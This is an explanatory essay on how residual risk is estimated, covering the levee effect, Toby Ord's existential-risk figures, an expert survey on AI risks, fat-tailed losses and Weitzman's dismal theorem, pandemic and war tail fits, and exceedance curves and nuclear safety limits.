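Levees, the embankments that keep rivers off their floodplains, can add risk even if nobody changes their behavior. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a study of the Sny Island levee district on the Mississippi, in which researchers modeled floods of four sizes with and without the levees, including cases where the levees fail. The levees prevent about $51 million a year in flood damage, mostly to farms. But for up to a third of the homes behind them, and 22% of the commercial buildings, the risk of damage is higher than it would be without levees, because a levee failure is so destructive. The levees' effectiveness is therefore positive for the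 district as a whole but negative for many of the people in it. The levees also worsen flooding outside the district, adding up to 8 feet of water in Hannibal, Missouri, in some of the modeled floods.

Levees can also encourage people to build on the land behind them, which researchers call the levee effect. Suppose a levee makes floods ten times rarer, and developers then build so much that a flood would do twelve times the damage:

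| Situation | Yearly chance of a flood | Loss in a flood | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levee, few buildings | 1 in 10 | $10 million | $1 million |
| Levee, few buildings | 1 in 100 | $10 million | $0.1 million |
| Levee, many buildings | 1 in 100 | $120 million | $1.2 million |
| Levee removed, many buildings | 1 in 10 | $120 million | $12 million |

Inherent risk now has two possible meanings. If it is the risk had nobody built the levee, it is $1 million a year, and the levee has increased the risk by 20%. If it is the risk after someone removes the levee tomorrow, it is $12 million a year, and the levee reduces the risk by 90%. A city needs the first figure to decide whether to build a levee and the second to decide whether to maintain one. Protecht's advice to remove only the named control does not show which figure to use, because the levee is the named control in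 both cases.

There is good evidence that levees attract building, but less evidence that they attract enough to cancel their benefits. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) found that new levees in the United States raised the rate of housing development by more than 50% compared with unprotected areas. The effect lasted for decades but weakened over time. In the example above, the value at risk would have to grow tenfold before the levee stopped being worthwhile, so development that is 50% faster would take a long time to cancel the levee's benefits. Georgic and Klaiber conclude that development may partially offset the reduction in risk.

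*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, by Ding, Lin and colleagues, makes a similar comparison using thousands of American levee systems and about 70 years of land-use data. After construction, urban areas behind the levees grew faster relative to the surrounding counties. Later laws and regulations seem to have gradually reversed this. The study measured urban growth rather than flood risk, so it can't show whether total risk rose.

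*Uncertainty in Household Behavior Drives Large Variation* (2025) notes that many studies suggest an overall rise in risk, but finds that the size of the levee effect varies widely with assumptions about household behavior. According to Yoon, Chowdhury and colleagues, planners tend to leave the effect out of their calculations, partly because it is hard to model, and this omission biases them towards large structures.

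Flood maps may have a similar effect, though they involve no construction. *How the ‘Safe Development Paradox’ Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth*, from the Association of State Floodplain Managers, reports research suggesting that official maps of high-risk zones push building to just outside the zones' boundaries. As much as 24% of American development lies within 250 meters of a 100-year floodplain, the area with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. That figure alone is weak evidence that maps shift development, because people have always settled near rivers.

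Cities can also prevent the extra building, so a levee's effectiveness depends partly on local planning. Bullard Center's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* summarizes a study in which more than 75% of jurisdictions had curbed floodplain construction since 2001, largely through ordinary zoning and permit decisions.

### What Toby Ord's estimates assume

The baseline is even harder to pin down for existential risk. In the best-known estimates, from *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. The largest contributions to that total were 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. One might take 1 in 6 as the inherent risk and estimate how much a proposed mitigation would remove.

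But Ord's figure already accounts for mitigations that nobody has carried out yet. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he said he expects people to take the dangers more seriously as the technologies mature and near misses occur. If humanity kept mostly ignoring the risks, his estimate would be about 1 in 3. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets, of which humanity will probably remove one and could remove both if it made a serious effort.

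Even 1 in 3 is not the inherent risk, because it assumes business as usual. Ord agreed with his interviewers that this means roughly the present level of effort rather than none, so it includes today's biosafety rules and arms control. He gave no estimate for a world without them. He found even business as usual hard to define, which is partly why he published the 1 in 6, his probability that the catastrophe actually happens.

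To see what subtracting a mitigation from such an estimate would mean, let B be the risk if nobody adopts the mitigation, e its effectiveness, and q the probability that people will adopt it anyway. The forecaster's overall estimate is then B(1 − qe), and guaranteeing adoption lowers it to B(1 − e). For a mitigation that would halve a risk of 1 in 3:

| Forecaster's probability of adoption | Published estimate | Risk if adoption is certain | Reduction |
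|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 50% |
| 50% | 25% | 16.7% | 33% |
| 100% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0% |

In the last row, applying the 50% reduction to the published estimate would give 8.3% and count the same mitigation twice. The formula also assumes that adoption is equally likely however dangerous the world is. Ord expects visible dangers to prompt a response, so the real relationship is probably more complicated.

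Readers usually cannot make this correction, because forecasters rarely state q. Michael Aird, who compiled a database of existential-risk estimates, warns that it is often hard to tell what a forecaster is estimating or which conditions they assume. Aird (2020) lists both Ord's 17% and the philosopher Will MacAskill's 1% for the 21st century. Some of that gap could come from different expectations about humanity's response, but readers can't tell how much from the figures alone.

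The uncertainty in the estimates is also larger than the effect of changing the baseline. Ord wrote that each of his figures for individual risks could easily be three times too high or too low, whereas his estimates of total risk under the two baselines differ by a factor of two. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird suspects that even a factor of three is too confident. The ratio between the two totals could still be more reliable than either total, since an error in Ord's estimate of the danger from AI would affect both.

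A fall in a risk estimate also does not show that a mitigation worked. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord gives two reasons why he now considers climate change less of an existential risk. Efforts to cut emissions have put the world on a lower emissions path than business as usual, which reduced the risk. Scientists have also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes extreme warming less likely and means the risk had always been lower than people feared. Someone who measured the effect of climate policy by subtracting the new estimate from the old one would credit the policy with this second change as well as the first.

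### A survey of 272 experts

Researchers can get around this problem by asking for two estimates, one with extra mitigation and one without. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, using a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries through direct invitations, referrals, professional networks and a public form. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Of those recruited, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

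The survey covered 24 kinds of risk. Participants rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy. Participants did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments add no AI-specific mitigations to their existing practices. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

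The mean probabilities of catastrophe for four of the risks were:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Implied reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Even with pragmatic mitigations, all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more, and five stayed above 10%. Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks.

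The last column shows only the effect of further safety efforts, not of all AI safety measures, because business as usual already includes the refusal training, monitoring and security that companies had in late 2025. If those existing measures help at all, the inherent risk would be higher than 21.5%. The baseline also changes, because a safeguard that was an extra mitigation in 2025 becomes part of business as usual once companies adopt it.

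The experts may not have imagined the same mitigations either. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they worried that details such as a percentage of GDP would anchor people on numbers whose practical meaning was unclear. Suppose half the raters pictured strict licensing that would cut a risk from 20% to 4%, and the other half pictured voluntary pledges that would leave it at 20%. The average would be 12%, although no rater expected that result. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which mitigations would work. They also could not tell whether the risks with larger reductions were easier to address or simply started higher and had further to fall.

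Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It does not measure how accurate such experts tend to be. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for much worse catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten, but their two scenarios differ by far less than that.

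## The objection from fat-tailed losses

Assessors who agree on a baseline still need an average loss. For some hazards, that average depends almost entirely on events too rare to appear in any record, and for a few it may not be finite.

### Hurricane records

The tail of a loss distribution covers the largest losses. In a thin tail, probabilities fall at least exponentially as losses grow, so extremes soon become negligible. Human height has thin tails, so the tallest 1% of adults account for barely more than 1% of the combined height of all adults. In a fat tail, probabilities fall much more slowly, and a single event can cause more loss than all the others combined.

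Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, compare two ways of measuring hurricanes. Meteorologists rate a storm's intensity by its central pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. The record is 872 hectopascals, set by Patricia in 2015 and about 1% lower than the previous record. Damage varies far more. Katrina, the costliest hurricane since 1980, caused about 10% more damage than the second costliest, which caused 44% more than the third. Intensity therefore seems to have a thin tail and damage a fat one. When Conte and Kelly fitted a normal distribution (the bell curve) to hurricane damage, it implied that one storm in a hundred would cost more than $31.1 billion, but three of the last 71 had exceeded that amount.

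### Where the expected loss lies

The standard example of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution:

P(L > x) = (m/x)^a

Here L is the loss from one event, m is the smallest possible loss, and x is any size from m upwards. The exponent a determines how quickly large losses become rare, and a smaller exponent means a fatter tail. A loss ten times as large is a hundred times as rare if a = 2, but only ten times as rare if a = 1.

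The mean is the sum of all losses x from m to infinity, each weighted by its probability density, a·m^a / x^(a+1), so each size of loss contributes in proportion to 1/x^a. This sum is am/(a − 1) if a is greater than 1 and infinite if a is 1 or less. When a = 1, for example, losses between m and 10m add as much to it as losses between 10m and 100m, or in any later tenfold range. Any real set of records still has a finite average, but when a is 1 or less, that average tends to keep rising as the records get longer.

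The same integral gives the share of expected loss that comes from the largest events. The largest fraction p of events are those above a size X for which (m/X)^a = p, so X = m·p^(−1/a). Their contribution is a·m^a·X^(1−a) / (a − 1). Dividing by the mean leaves (X/m)^(1−a), and substituting for X gives

Share of expected loss from the largest fraction p = p^(1 − 1/a)

Suppose a mitigation stops every event except the largest 1%. Its supplier might call it 99% effective, which suggests a residual risk of 1% of the inherent risk. The true figure depends on the exponent:

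| Exponent a | Mean loss | Share of expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5m | 4.6% |
| 2 | 2m | 10% |
| 1.1 | 11m | 66% |

At a = 1.1, the loss-weighted effectiveness is only 34%. The operator may not see this in its records, because after 50 incidents there is still about a 60% chance that none was among the largest 1%.

### Rarer fires, smaller fires and firebreaks

The exponent also determines which kind of mitigation works best. Suppose the number of buildings a fire destroys in a city follows a Pareto distribution. The city could inspect wiring to make fires rarer. It could buy faster fire engines, so that each fire destroys a fraction of the buildings it otherwise would. Or it could clear firebreaks that no fire can cross, so that no fire destroys more than one district.

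If inspections make fires k times rarer, the probability of exceeding any given size in a year falls by a factor of k. If the engines make each fire k times smaller, a fire destroys more than x buildings only if it would otherwise have destroyed more than kx. That probability is (m/kx)^a, so in the tail the engines divide the exceedance probability by k^a. For k = 10, the chance of a fire above some disastrous size falls by these factors:

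| Exponent a | Fires ten times rarer | Fires ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 4 |

When a is above 1, both measures cut the expected loss by 90%, but the engines do more to prevent a disaster, especially if the tail is fairly thin. When a is below 1, the inspections do more to prevent one.

If a is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite and stays infinite after any proportional cut, so the formula gives the same residual risk for a mitigation with e = 0.1 as for one with e = 0.99. Only the firebreaks make the expected loss finite, because they cap the size of a fire. The expected loss still depends heavily on the cap. With a = 0.5 and a smallest loss of one building, it is about 200 buildings per fire if the cap is 10,000 and about 2,000 if the cap is a million. If one large fire in a hundred can jump the firebreaks and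 then spread as before, the expected loss is infinite again.

Economic models of catastrophe do not always distinguish between these measures. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) estimates the benefits of halving the total risk from human-made catastrophes over the next hundred years, which is a cut in frequency. This is reasonable for extinction, which does not vary in severity, but it would be less suitable for comparing a policy that prevents outbreaks with one that keeps them small.

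### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists have argued about fat tails mostly in connection with climate change. The debate began with the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman. His paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) showed that having to learn about a risk from limited data can make its tail fat, even if nobody assumed a fat tail at the start. He called this result the dismal theorem. A simple version has five steps.

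1. **Future consumption is uncertain.** Weitzman compares the present with a time about two centuries away. The growth of consumption between them, after climate damage, follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so a fall by half is as large a step as a further fall from a half to a quarter.
2. **Nobody knows the spread of the bell curve.** Economists have to infer it from a finite number of observations and their prior beliefs. Weitzman's prior makes very large spreads unlikely but never rules them out.
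3. **The uncertainty fattens the tail.** The forecast has to average over all the possible spreads. This turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, which looks much the same in the middle but has a tail that falls off as a power, like a Pareto distribution. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it thin.
4. **People value an extra unit of consumption more when they are poor.** Economists measure this with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a coefficient of 2, which Weitzman considers plausible, an extra unit is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved.
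5. **The expected value grows without limit.** The value of an extra unit rises exponentially with the size of the disaster on this logarithmic scale, while the probability falls only as a power. However unlikely the worst outcomes are, they eventually dominate the sum.

For example, suppose the probability that consumption halves h times falls as 1/h^10. Eight halvings are then about 26% as likely as seven, but an extra unit of consumption is worth four times as much, so they contribute slightly more to the total. Twenty-one halvings contribute about two and a half times as much as twenty, and the terms keep growing. Under a bell curve with a known spread, the probability falls by a larger factor with each halving. That factor soon exceeds four, and the terms then shrink.

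Taken literally, the result means people today should give up an unlimited amount to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman did not think the infinity itself was the issue, and he removed it by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He linked that minimum to the value society places on avoiding its own destruction. Economists infer the value of one life from how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of death, and their estimates are very roughly 100 times a person's annual consumption. The equivalent for civilization is presumably much higher, but no one knows how much.

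Under the theorem, the value of future consumption grows without limit as the value placed on civilization per person grows. In one of Weitzman's examples, civilization has a 0.5% chance of ending and its value per person is 1,000 times annual consumption. People should then be willing to pay 83% of their consumption to remove the danger. The same formula gives 33% if the value is 100 times annual consumption and 98% if it is 10,000 times. All three answers are finite, but they depend on a value that nobody can measure.

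### What Weitzman concluded

Weitzman denied that society should spend all its consumption on preventing climate change, and he warned against giving up cost-benefit analysis. He complained that economists presented their estimates as accurate and objective when the results depended on where they had cut off the tail. He thought that anyone who ignored the tail should explain why it did not matter, and he wanted researchers to study extreme scenarios instead of refining their estimates of likely ones. He called the theorem a generalized precautionary principle but admitted that he did not know how much extra caution it justified.

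Weitzman applied his argument more strongly to climate change than to asteroids. The probability of a large asteroid impact is very small, and it is well established because astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits and past collisions. He thought a climate catastrophe was far more likely and far less well understood. For illustration, he assumed a 5% chance that warming would eventually exceed 10°C and a 1% chance that it would exceed 20°C, though he called these figures "wildly uncertain". They now look too high, given the narrower range of warming that Ord cites.

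The middle of a distribution gives little help in judging such figures. Weitzman (2010), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, took three distributions for the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. He set them all to have a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C:

| Warming above | Normal | Log-normal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% | 15% |
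| 6°C | 1.9% | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| 10°C | 7 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 12°C | 3 in 10 billion | 0.02% | 0.8% |

In a log-normal distribution, the variable's logarithm follows a bell curve, and the tail lies between those of the other two distributions. The highest of the three probabilities is little more than three times the lowest at 6°C, but more than 20 million times the lowest at 12°C. If most of the expected damage comes from extreme warming, the choice of curve matters more than the figures scientists agree on.

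### Replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

William Nordhaus, who developed one of the standard economic models of climate change, accepted the mathematics but doubted that it applied. In his 2010 discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, he distinguishes two situations where tails matter. Suppose officials are deciding how far from a fault line to allow buildings. If they plan for the worst earthquake in a hundred years, the answer might be 100 meters. Under what he calls weak tail dominance, planning for rarer earthquakes changes the distance substantially, but it eventually settles. Under strong tail dominance, which is the situation the dismal theorem describes, the distance goes from 200 meters to 400 to 1,000 and never settles, so there is no best policy.

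Nordhaus showed that a fat tail is not enough to make the expected value of an extra unit of consumption infinite. In his simplified model, consumption falls to a fraction c of its normal level, and 1/c has a Pareto tail. That expected value is finite if the tail is thin enough relative to people's risk aversion. Weitzman gets an infinite value for any positive risk aversion because he puts the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption, which makes extreme poverty much more likely.

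To measure how fat the tail is, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than about 15%, the tail exponent was 4.2. He calculated that with an exponent of 3, the result would be infinite only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find. He concluded that "no loaded gun" of strong tail dominance had turned up so far.

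The margin is narrower than this suggests. Nordhaus's condition uses the exponent of the probability density, but he estimated the exponent of the cumulative distribution, which is one higher. The result becomes infinite once risk aversion reaches the cumulative exponent, so an exponent of 3 requires a risk aversion of only 3. For the worst disasters, with falls of more than 70%, he estimated an exponent of 2.4 with a standard error of 0.75, which is not clearly above Weitzman's risk aversion of 2. Countries in ruins can also import food and receive aid, but neither would be available in a global collapse.

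Nordhaus had better grounds for criticizing Weitzman's climate figures. Weitzman had averaged the upper limits from 22 studies. If the studies are at least partly independent, combining them should narrow the range, just as pooling several opinion polls gives a smaller margin of error than a typical single poll. Nordhaus also used ice-core records to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 12°C of warming.

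Nordhaus's most useful objection for residual risk is that the theorem concerns the size of a danger and contains no policies, whereas a decision depends on how much of the danger a policy would remove. If an asteroid could destroy the Earth and nothing could deflect it, the expected loss might be enormous, but it would not affect what anyone should do. Nordhaus also objected that, without a minimum level of consumption, Weitzman's utility function implies spending $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, which he thought absurd.

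Robert Pindyck, another economist, set an upper limit on how valuable an extra unit of consumption can become. According to Conte and Kelly, the amount worth paying then depends on ordinary inputs such as the likelihood of disaster and the cost of reducing the risk. With such a limit, a moderately bad outcome with a substantial probability can matter more than a terrible one with a tiny probability, and Pindyck constructed cases in which people should pay more to avoid a thin-tailed risk than a fat-tailed one. But the result still depends on where the limit is set, as Weitzman argued.

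### How much the bounds matter

Conte and Kelly review later studies that tried various limits. Costello and colleagues found that people should pay 3–5% of consumption to eliminate climate damage, whether the highest possible warming was 20°C or 50°C. But they assumed that 11°C of warming would cost only 20% of GDP, while Weitzman thought that 10–20°C might destroy civilization. Newbold and Daigneault instead set a minimum on consumption. They found that preventing all warming was worth about 10% of consumption a year if the minimum was 0.5% of today's level, and 99% if it was one ten-millionth of today's level.

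Dietz (2014), in *Climate change mitigation as catastrophic risk management*, agrees that there must be some limit, since humanity does not channel vast resources into preventing large meteorite strikes, but notes that no evidence shows whether the limit is 25% of global GDP, 75% or 99%. Evidence on damages was also limited. When he wrote, there were 17 estimates of the global economic cost of warming, and none covered more than 3°C. Many different curves fit those estimates equally well but diverge above that level.

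A fat tail makes the total impossible to pin down, but a decision can sometimes be made by comparing it with a known cost. Conte and Kelly note that in Nordhaus's own model, eliminating carbon emissions would cost about 7.4% of world GDP. If avoiding the risk is worth at least that much, the recommendation is to eliminate emissions, whether the true value is 10% or 99%.

Cutting emissions also changes the shape of the tail, because it prevents more damage when the climate turns out to be very sensitive. In a model by Millner, a modest cut is enough if it thins the tail effectively, but people remain willing to pay an unlimited amount if the cut is sufficiently ineffective. The firebreaks differ from a proportional reduction in fires in a similar way. Kelly and Tan found that a few decades of temperature data would also thin the tail considerably, in time for governments to adjust their policies.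 Climate change is slow enough to allow this delay, but an engineered pandemic could be over before anyone had learned much about its tail.

Conte and Kelly conclude that the evidence does not contradict Weitzman's description of a fat tail, but they knew of no study testing whether the estimated probabilities of extreme warming fall exponentially or as a power law. Researchers still disagree about what to do in the meantime. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* contrasts Kemp and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that expected values are insufficient for assessing catastrophic climate risks, with Shulman and Thornley, who argued in 2025 that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on global catastrophes. These views are compatible if the standard analysis gives a lower bound, because it can then justify more spending without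 showing how much more would be worthwhile.

### Pandemics and the size of the population

A disaster cannot kill more people than are alive, so no distribution of deaths can have an infinite mean. This limit may not solve the problem, however.

Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, observes that an epidemic's death toll can have a fat tail even when its growth rate has a thin one. Growth compounds, so a modest difference in the rate can produce a very large difference in deaths. If each further doubling of the death toll is 35% less likely than the one before, the toll follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 0.62.

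In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) estimated an exponent of about that size from records of 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death, the deadliest of them, accounts for a large part of the total.

Cirillo and Taleb took the world's population in 2020, 7.7 billion, as the upper limit on deaths. Standard methods for extreme events are awkward to use on a bounded distribution, so they first rescaled the data in a way that leaves ordinary death tolls almost unchanged but moves the limit to infinity. They fitted a fat tail to the rescaled data and then converted the result back into deaths. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, this gave a mean of 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the records. They call the higher figure a shadow mean, because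 it includes disasters that the distribution implies but that have not happened yet.

The limit makes the expected loss finite, but most of that loss still comes from pandemics larger than any on record. In a simple Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.62 that runs from 200,000 to 7.7 billion deaths, about 79% of the expected deaths come from pandemics that would kill more than 150 million people, roughly the largest toll on record. A mitigation that would have worked perfectly against every past pandemic could therefore leave about four-fifths of the expected deaths.

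The exponent is far from certain. Cirillo and Taleb estimated its inverse as 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. An infinite mean (before the limit applies) requires an inverse of 1 or more, and the estimate is only about 1.2 standard errors above that. To test whether errors in the historical death tolls could explain the result, they randomly changed each toll by up to 20% in 10,000 copies of the data, and the estimate stayed above 1. This is good evidence against one kind of error, but it does not make up for having few very large epidemics to study.

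Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits the same 72 epidemics equally well. He drew 72 random values from it and ran the same diagnostic tests. The results looked almost the same as those for the real epidemics, so the tests cannot show that the tail is a power law. He also found that the exponent depends on which epidemics one includes. It was 0.34 for those with more than about 33,000 deaths and rose with the cut-off, as one would expect from a log-normal. A power law fitted acceptably only for the 21 largest.

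Corral's fitted distribution has a mean of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the average in the records. More than half of that comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist. Capping those epidemics at 7.7 billion deaths each still gives a mean of about 14 million. The two analyses differ on whether the tail is fat in the strict sense, but both imply that the historical average is too low.

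World population limits the loss only if we count just the people now alive. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* gives future generations the same weight as the present one in its main model and looks ahead on a scale of a million years. The resulting loss from extinction is finite, but it far exceeds 7.7 billion lives and depends on how long humanity would otherwise have survived.

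### Fitting a tail to six centuries of war

Estimates of extinction risk from war can depend heavily on the choice of data. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, a 2024 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses annual conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000 as a share of world population. In the worst year of the adjusted data, conflict killed about 1% of humanity. Extinction would be a loss a hundred times as large, so estimating its probability requires extending the tail well beyond any observation.

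The essay fits Pareto distributions to different portions of the same records:

| Years included in the fit | Yearly probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| The worst 48% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| The worst 32 years | About 9 in a trillion |

The first figure is close to an earlier estimate by Stephen Clare, who put the risk at 0.95% for the years 2023 to 2099. The second is more than ten million times lower. They differ this much because going from 1% of humanity to 100% divides the probability by 100^a, where a is the exponent. That factor is 100 for an exponent of 1 and 10 billion for an exponent of 5. Deaths fall off much faster among the worst years than among ordinary ones, so a fit to the worst years has a much higher exponent.

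The range widens further when the essay also fits 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of years, with the yearly probability of extinction running from zero to about 5%. The upper figure can't be right, since at that rate humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving the six centuries in the data. The essay favors the fit to the worst years because extinction would be an extreme event and those years are the closest to it. On that basis, it calls the risk astronomically low.

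There is a good case for concentrating on the extremes, but the 32 bad years provide fewer than 32 independent pieces of evidence, because deaths in one year of a war are closely related to deaths in the next. The worst years fall in the first half of the 17th century, largely because of the Thirty Years' War. They rank worst only after a correction for missing records, which assumes that the data include 4% of deaths in 1400 and 10% in 1700. The historian who suggested the correction called it little better than a wild guess. Without it, the worst years are those of the two world wars. Nearly all of the 601 years predate nuclear weapons, so the records may not describe the kind of war most likely to cause extinction.

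Suppose a treaty removed 90% of the extinction risk from war. The residual risk would be about 1 in 100,000 a year on the first fit and about 1 in a trillion on the second. If the treaty removed only 50%, both figures would be five times as high, which is a small change compared with the gap between them.

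## The case for fixed limits and scenario analysis

Knowing only that the residual risk is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a trillion would not help a government decide whether to sign such a treaty. Some engineers, regulators and planners would not base the decision on a single figure alone, even if it were precise. They use other methods, which can settle questions that R = I(1 − e) cannot, although most of these methods need a probability estimate at some point.

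### Kaplan and Garrick's triplets

Kaplan and Garrick proposed replacing a single number with a list of scenarios that answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? The answers for scenario i form a triplet ⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, Lᵢ⟩ of the scenario, its frequency and its loss.

To turn the list into a curve, an analyst sorts the scenarios by loss and adds up their frequencies, starting from the worst. For a factory with three scenarios:

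| Scenario | Frequency per year | Deaths | Frequency of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fire | 0.1 | 1 | 0.111 |
| Large fire | 0.01 | 10 | 0.011 |
| Explosion | 0.001 | 100 | 0.001 |

Plotting the last column against the number of deaths gives the exceedance curve. The area under the curve is the expected loss, 0.3 deaths a year. Many different curves have the same area, so an analyst can't recover the curve from the expected loss.

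The factory could install sprinklers that prevent every small fire, or blast walls that prevent every death from an explosion. Each option removes a third of the expected loss and leaves a residual risk of 0.2 deaths a year, so comparing residual risks gives no reason to prefer either. But the sprinklers leave a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an explosion that kills 100 people, while the worst scenario with the walls kills 10. A manager who most wants to avoid a large accident can see from the curves that the walls are better.

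When the frequencies are uncertain, Kaplan and Garrick suggested drawing a family of curves, each with a stated level of confidence. They also suggested adding a catch-all scenario for everything the analyst had not thought of. This at least makes the gap in the list visible, though the scenario's frequency is a guess.

For some natural catastrophes, scientists can estimate points on the curve. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND report for the US government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) estimate that an asteroid about 30 meters wide, enough to devastate a city, hits the Earth about every 100 years. One 300 meters wide hits about every 100,000 years, and one 3,000 meters wide, which would cause global devastation, about every 10 million years. They put the yearly probability of a volcanic supereruption at 6.7 in 100,000, or about once in 15,000 years. Risks that depend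 on human decisions are much harder to plot. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%, and Willis and colleagues call the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe deeply uncertain.

### Ten deaths a year or a billion at once

An activity that kills ten people every year and one that has a yearly 1-in-100-million chance of killing a billion both have an expected loss of ten deaths a year. A mitigation with e = 0.9 would leave each with a residual risk of one expected death a year.

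The first activity kills 100 people in a decade, so investigators can study the deaths and find out whether the mitigation works. The second has only a 1-in-10-million chance of killing anyone in that time, so even a useless mitigation would almost certainly have a perfect record. If it did fail, there might be no functioning government left to improve it.

Defenders of expected loss have a good reply to part of this. If a billion deaths would also destroy food supplies and governments, the analyst should enter a loss greater than a billion deaths. The two activities would then have different expected losses. But the larger number depends on the value of civilization, which Weitzman's dismal theorem does not measure.

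An exceedance curve lets a regulator set limits without agreeing on that value. Under a Dutch guideline for hazardous installations, the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least 10 people should be below 1 in 100,000. The limit is 1 in 10 million for at least 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for at least 1,000. A plant with a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of killing 10 people meets the guideline, while one with a 1-in-100-million chance of killing 1,000 exceeds it tenfold, although both have the same expected number of deaths.

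The Kalkar judges did not say how fast the acceptable probability should fall as the harm grows. Under the Dutch approach, it should fall a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in deaths. Companies may then have to spend more to prevent one expected death in a large accident than in a small one, so with a fixed budget, more people could die on average.

### Accidents that designers must rule out

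International safety standards require designers of new nuclear reactors to "practically eliminate" accident sequences that would lead to a large or early release of radioactive material. A release is large if protective measures limited in area and duration would not be enough, and early if people nearby would not have time to protect themselves. Designers can meet the requirement by making the sequence physically impossible or by showing with high confidence that it is extremely unlikely.

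A melting reactor core can produce hydrogen, which may explode and break open the containment building. Some plants fill the containment with nitrogen during operation so that the hydrogen cannot burn for lack of oxygen. Engineers have no comparable way to rule out a burst in the reactor's steel pressure vessel. They have to argue that a burst is extremely unlikely, based on the quality of the steel, the design margins and regular inspections.

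Practical elimination forbids a designer from leaving an early-release sequence alone and making up for it by preventing more small accidents, however little the sequence contributes to expected loss. If the only aim were a low residual risk, this trade would be allowed.

"Extremely unlikely" is a statement about probability, so regulators still rely on the calculation. Finland, for example, requires the estimated frequency of a large release to be below 1 in 2 million per reactor-year. But international guidance says that designers should not claim practical elimination solely because an accident sequence falls below a numerical cut-off. They also need an engineering argument for why the sequence cannot realistically happen.

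### The argument from ruin

The best-known argument for absolute limits comes from Taleb, Rupert Read and three colleagues in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They distinguish ruin, which is irreversible, from harm that people can recover from, however severe. Averages are a poor guide to ruin because anyone who is ruined cannot keep taking the risk until their results approach the average.

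If an activity has a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin each year, the probability of surviving n years is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. This is 99% after a century, 37% after 10,000 years and less than 1% after 50,000. A mitigation with e = 0.9 makes the decline ten times slower but does not stop it. Taleb and colleagues conclude that no benefit can justify a risk of this kind, and that anyone who proposes such an activity has the burden of proving it safe.

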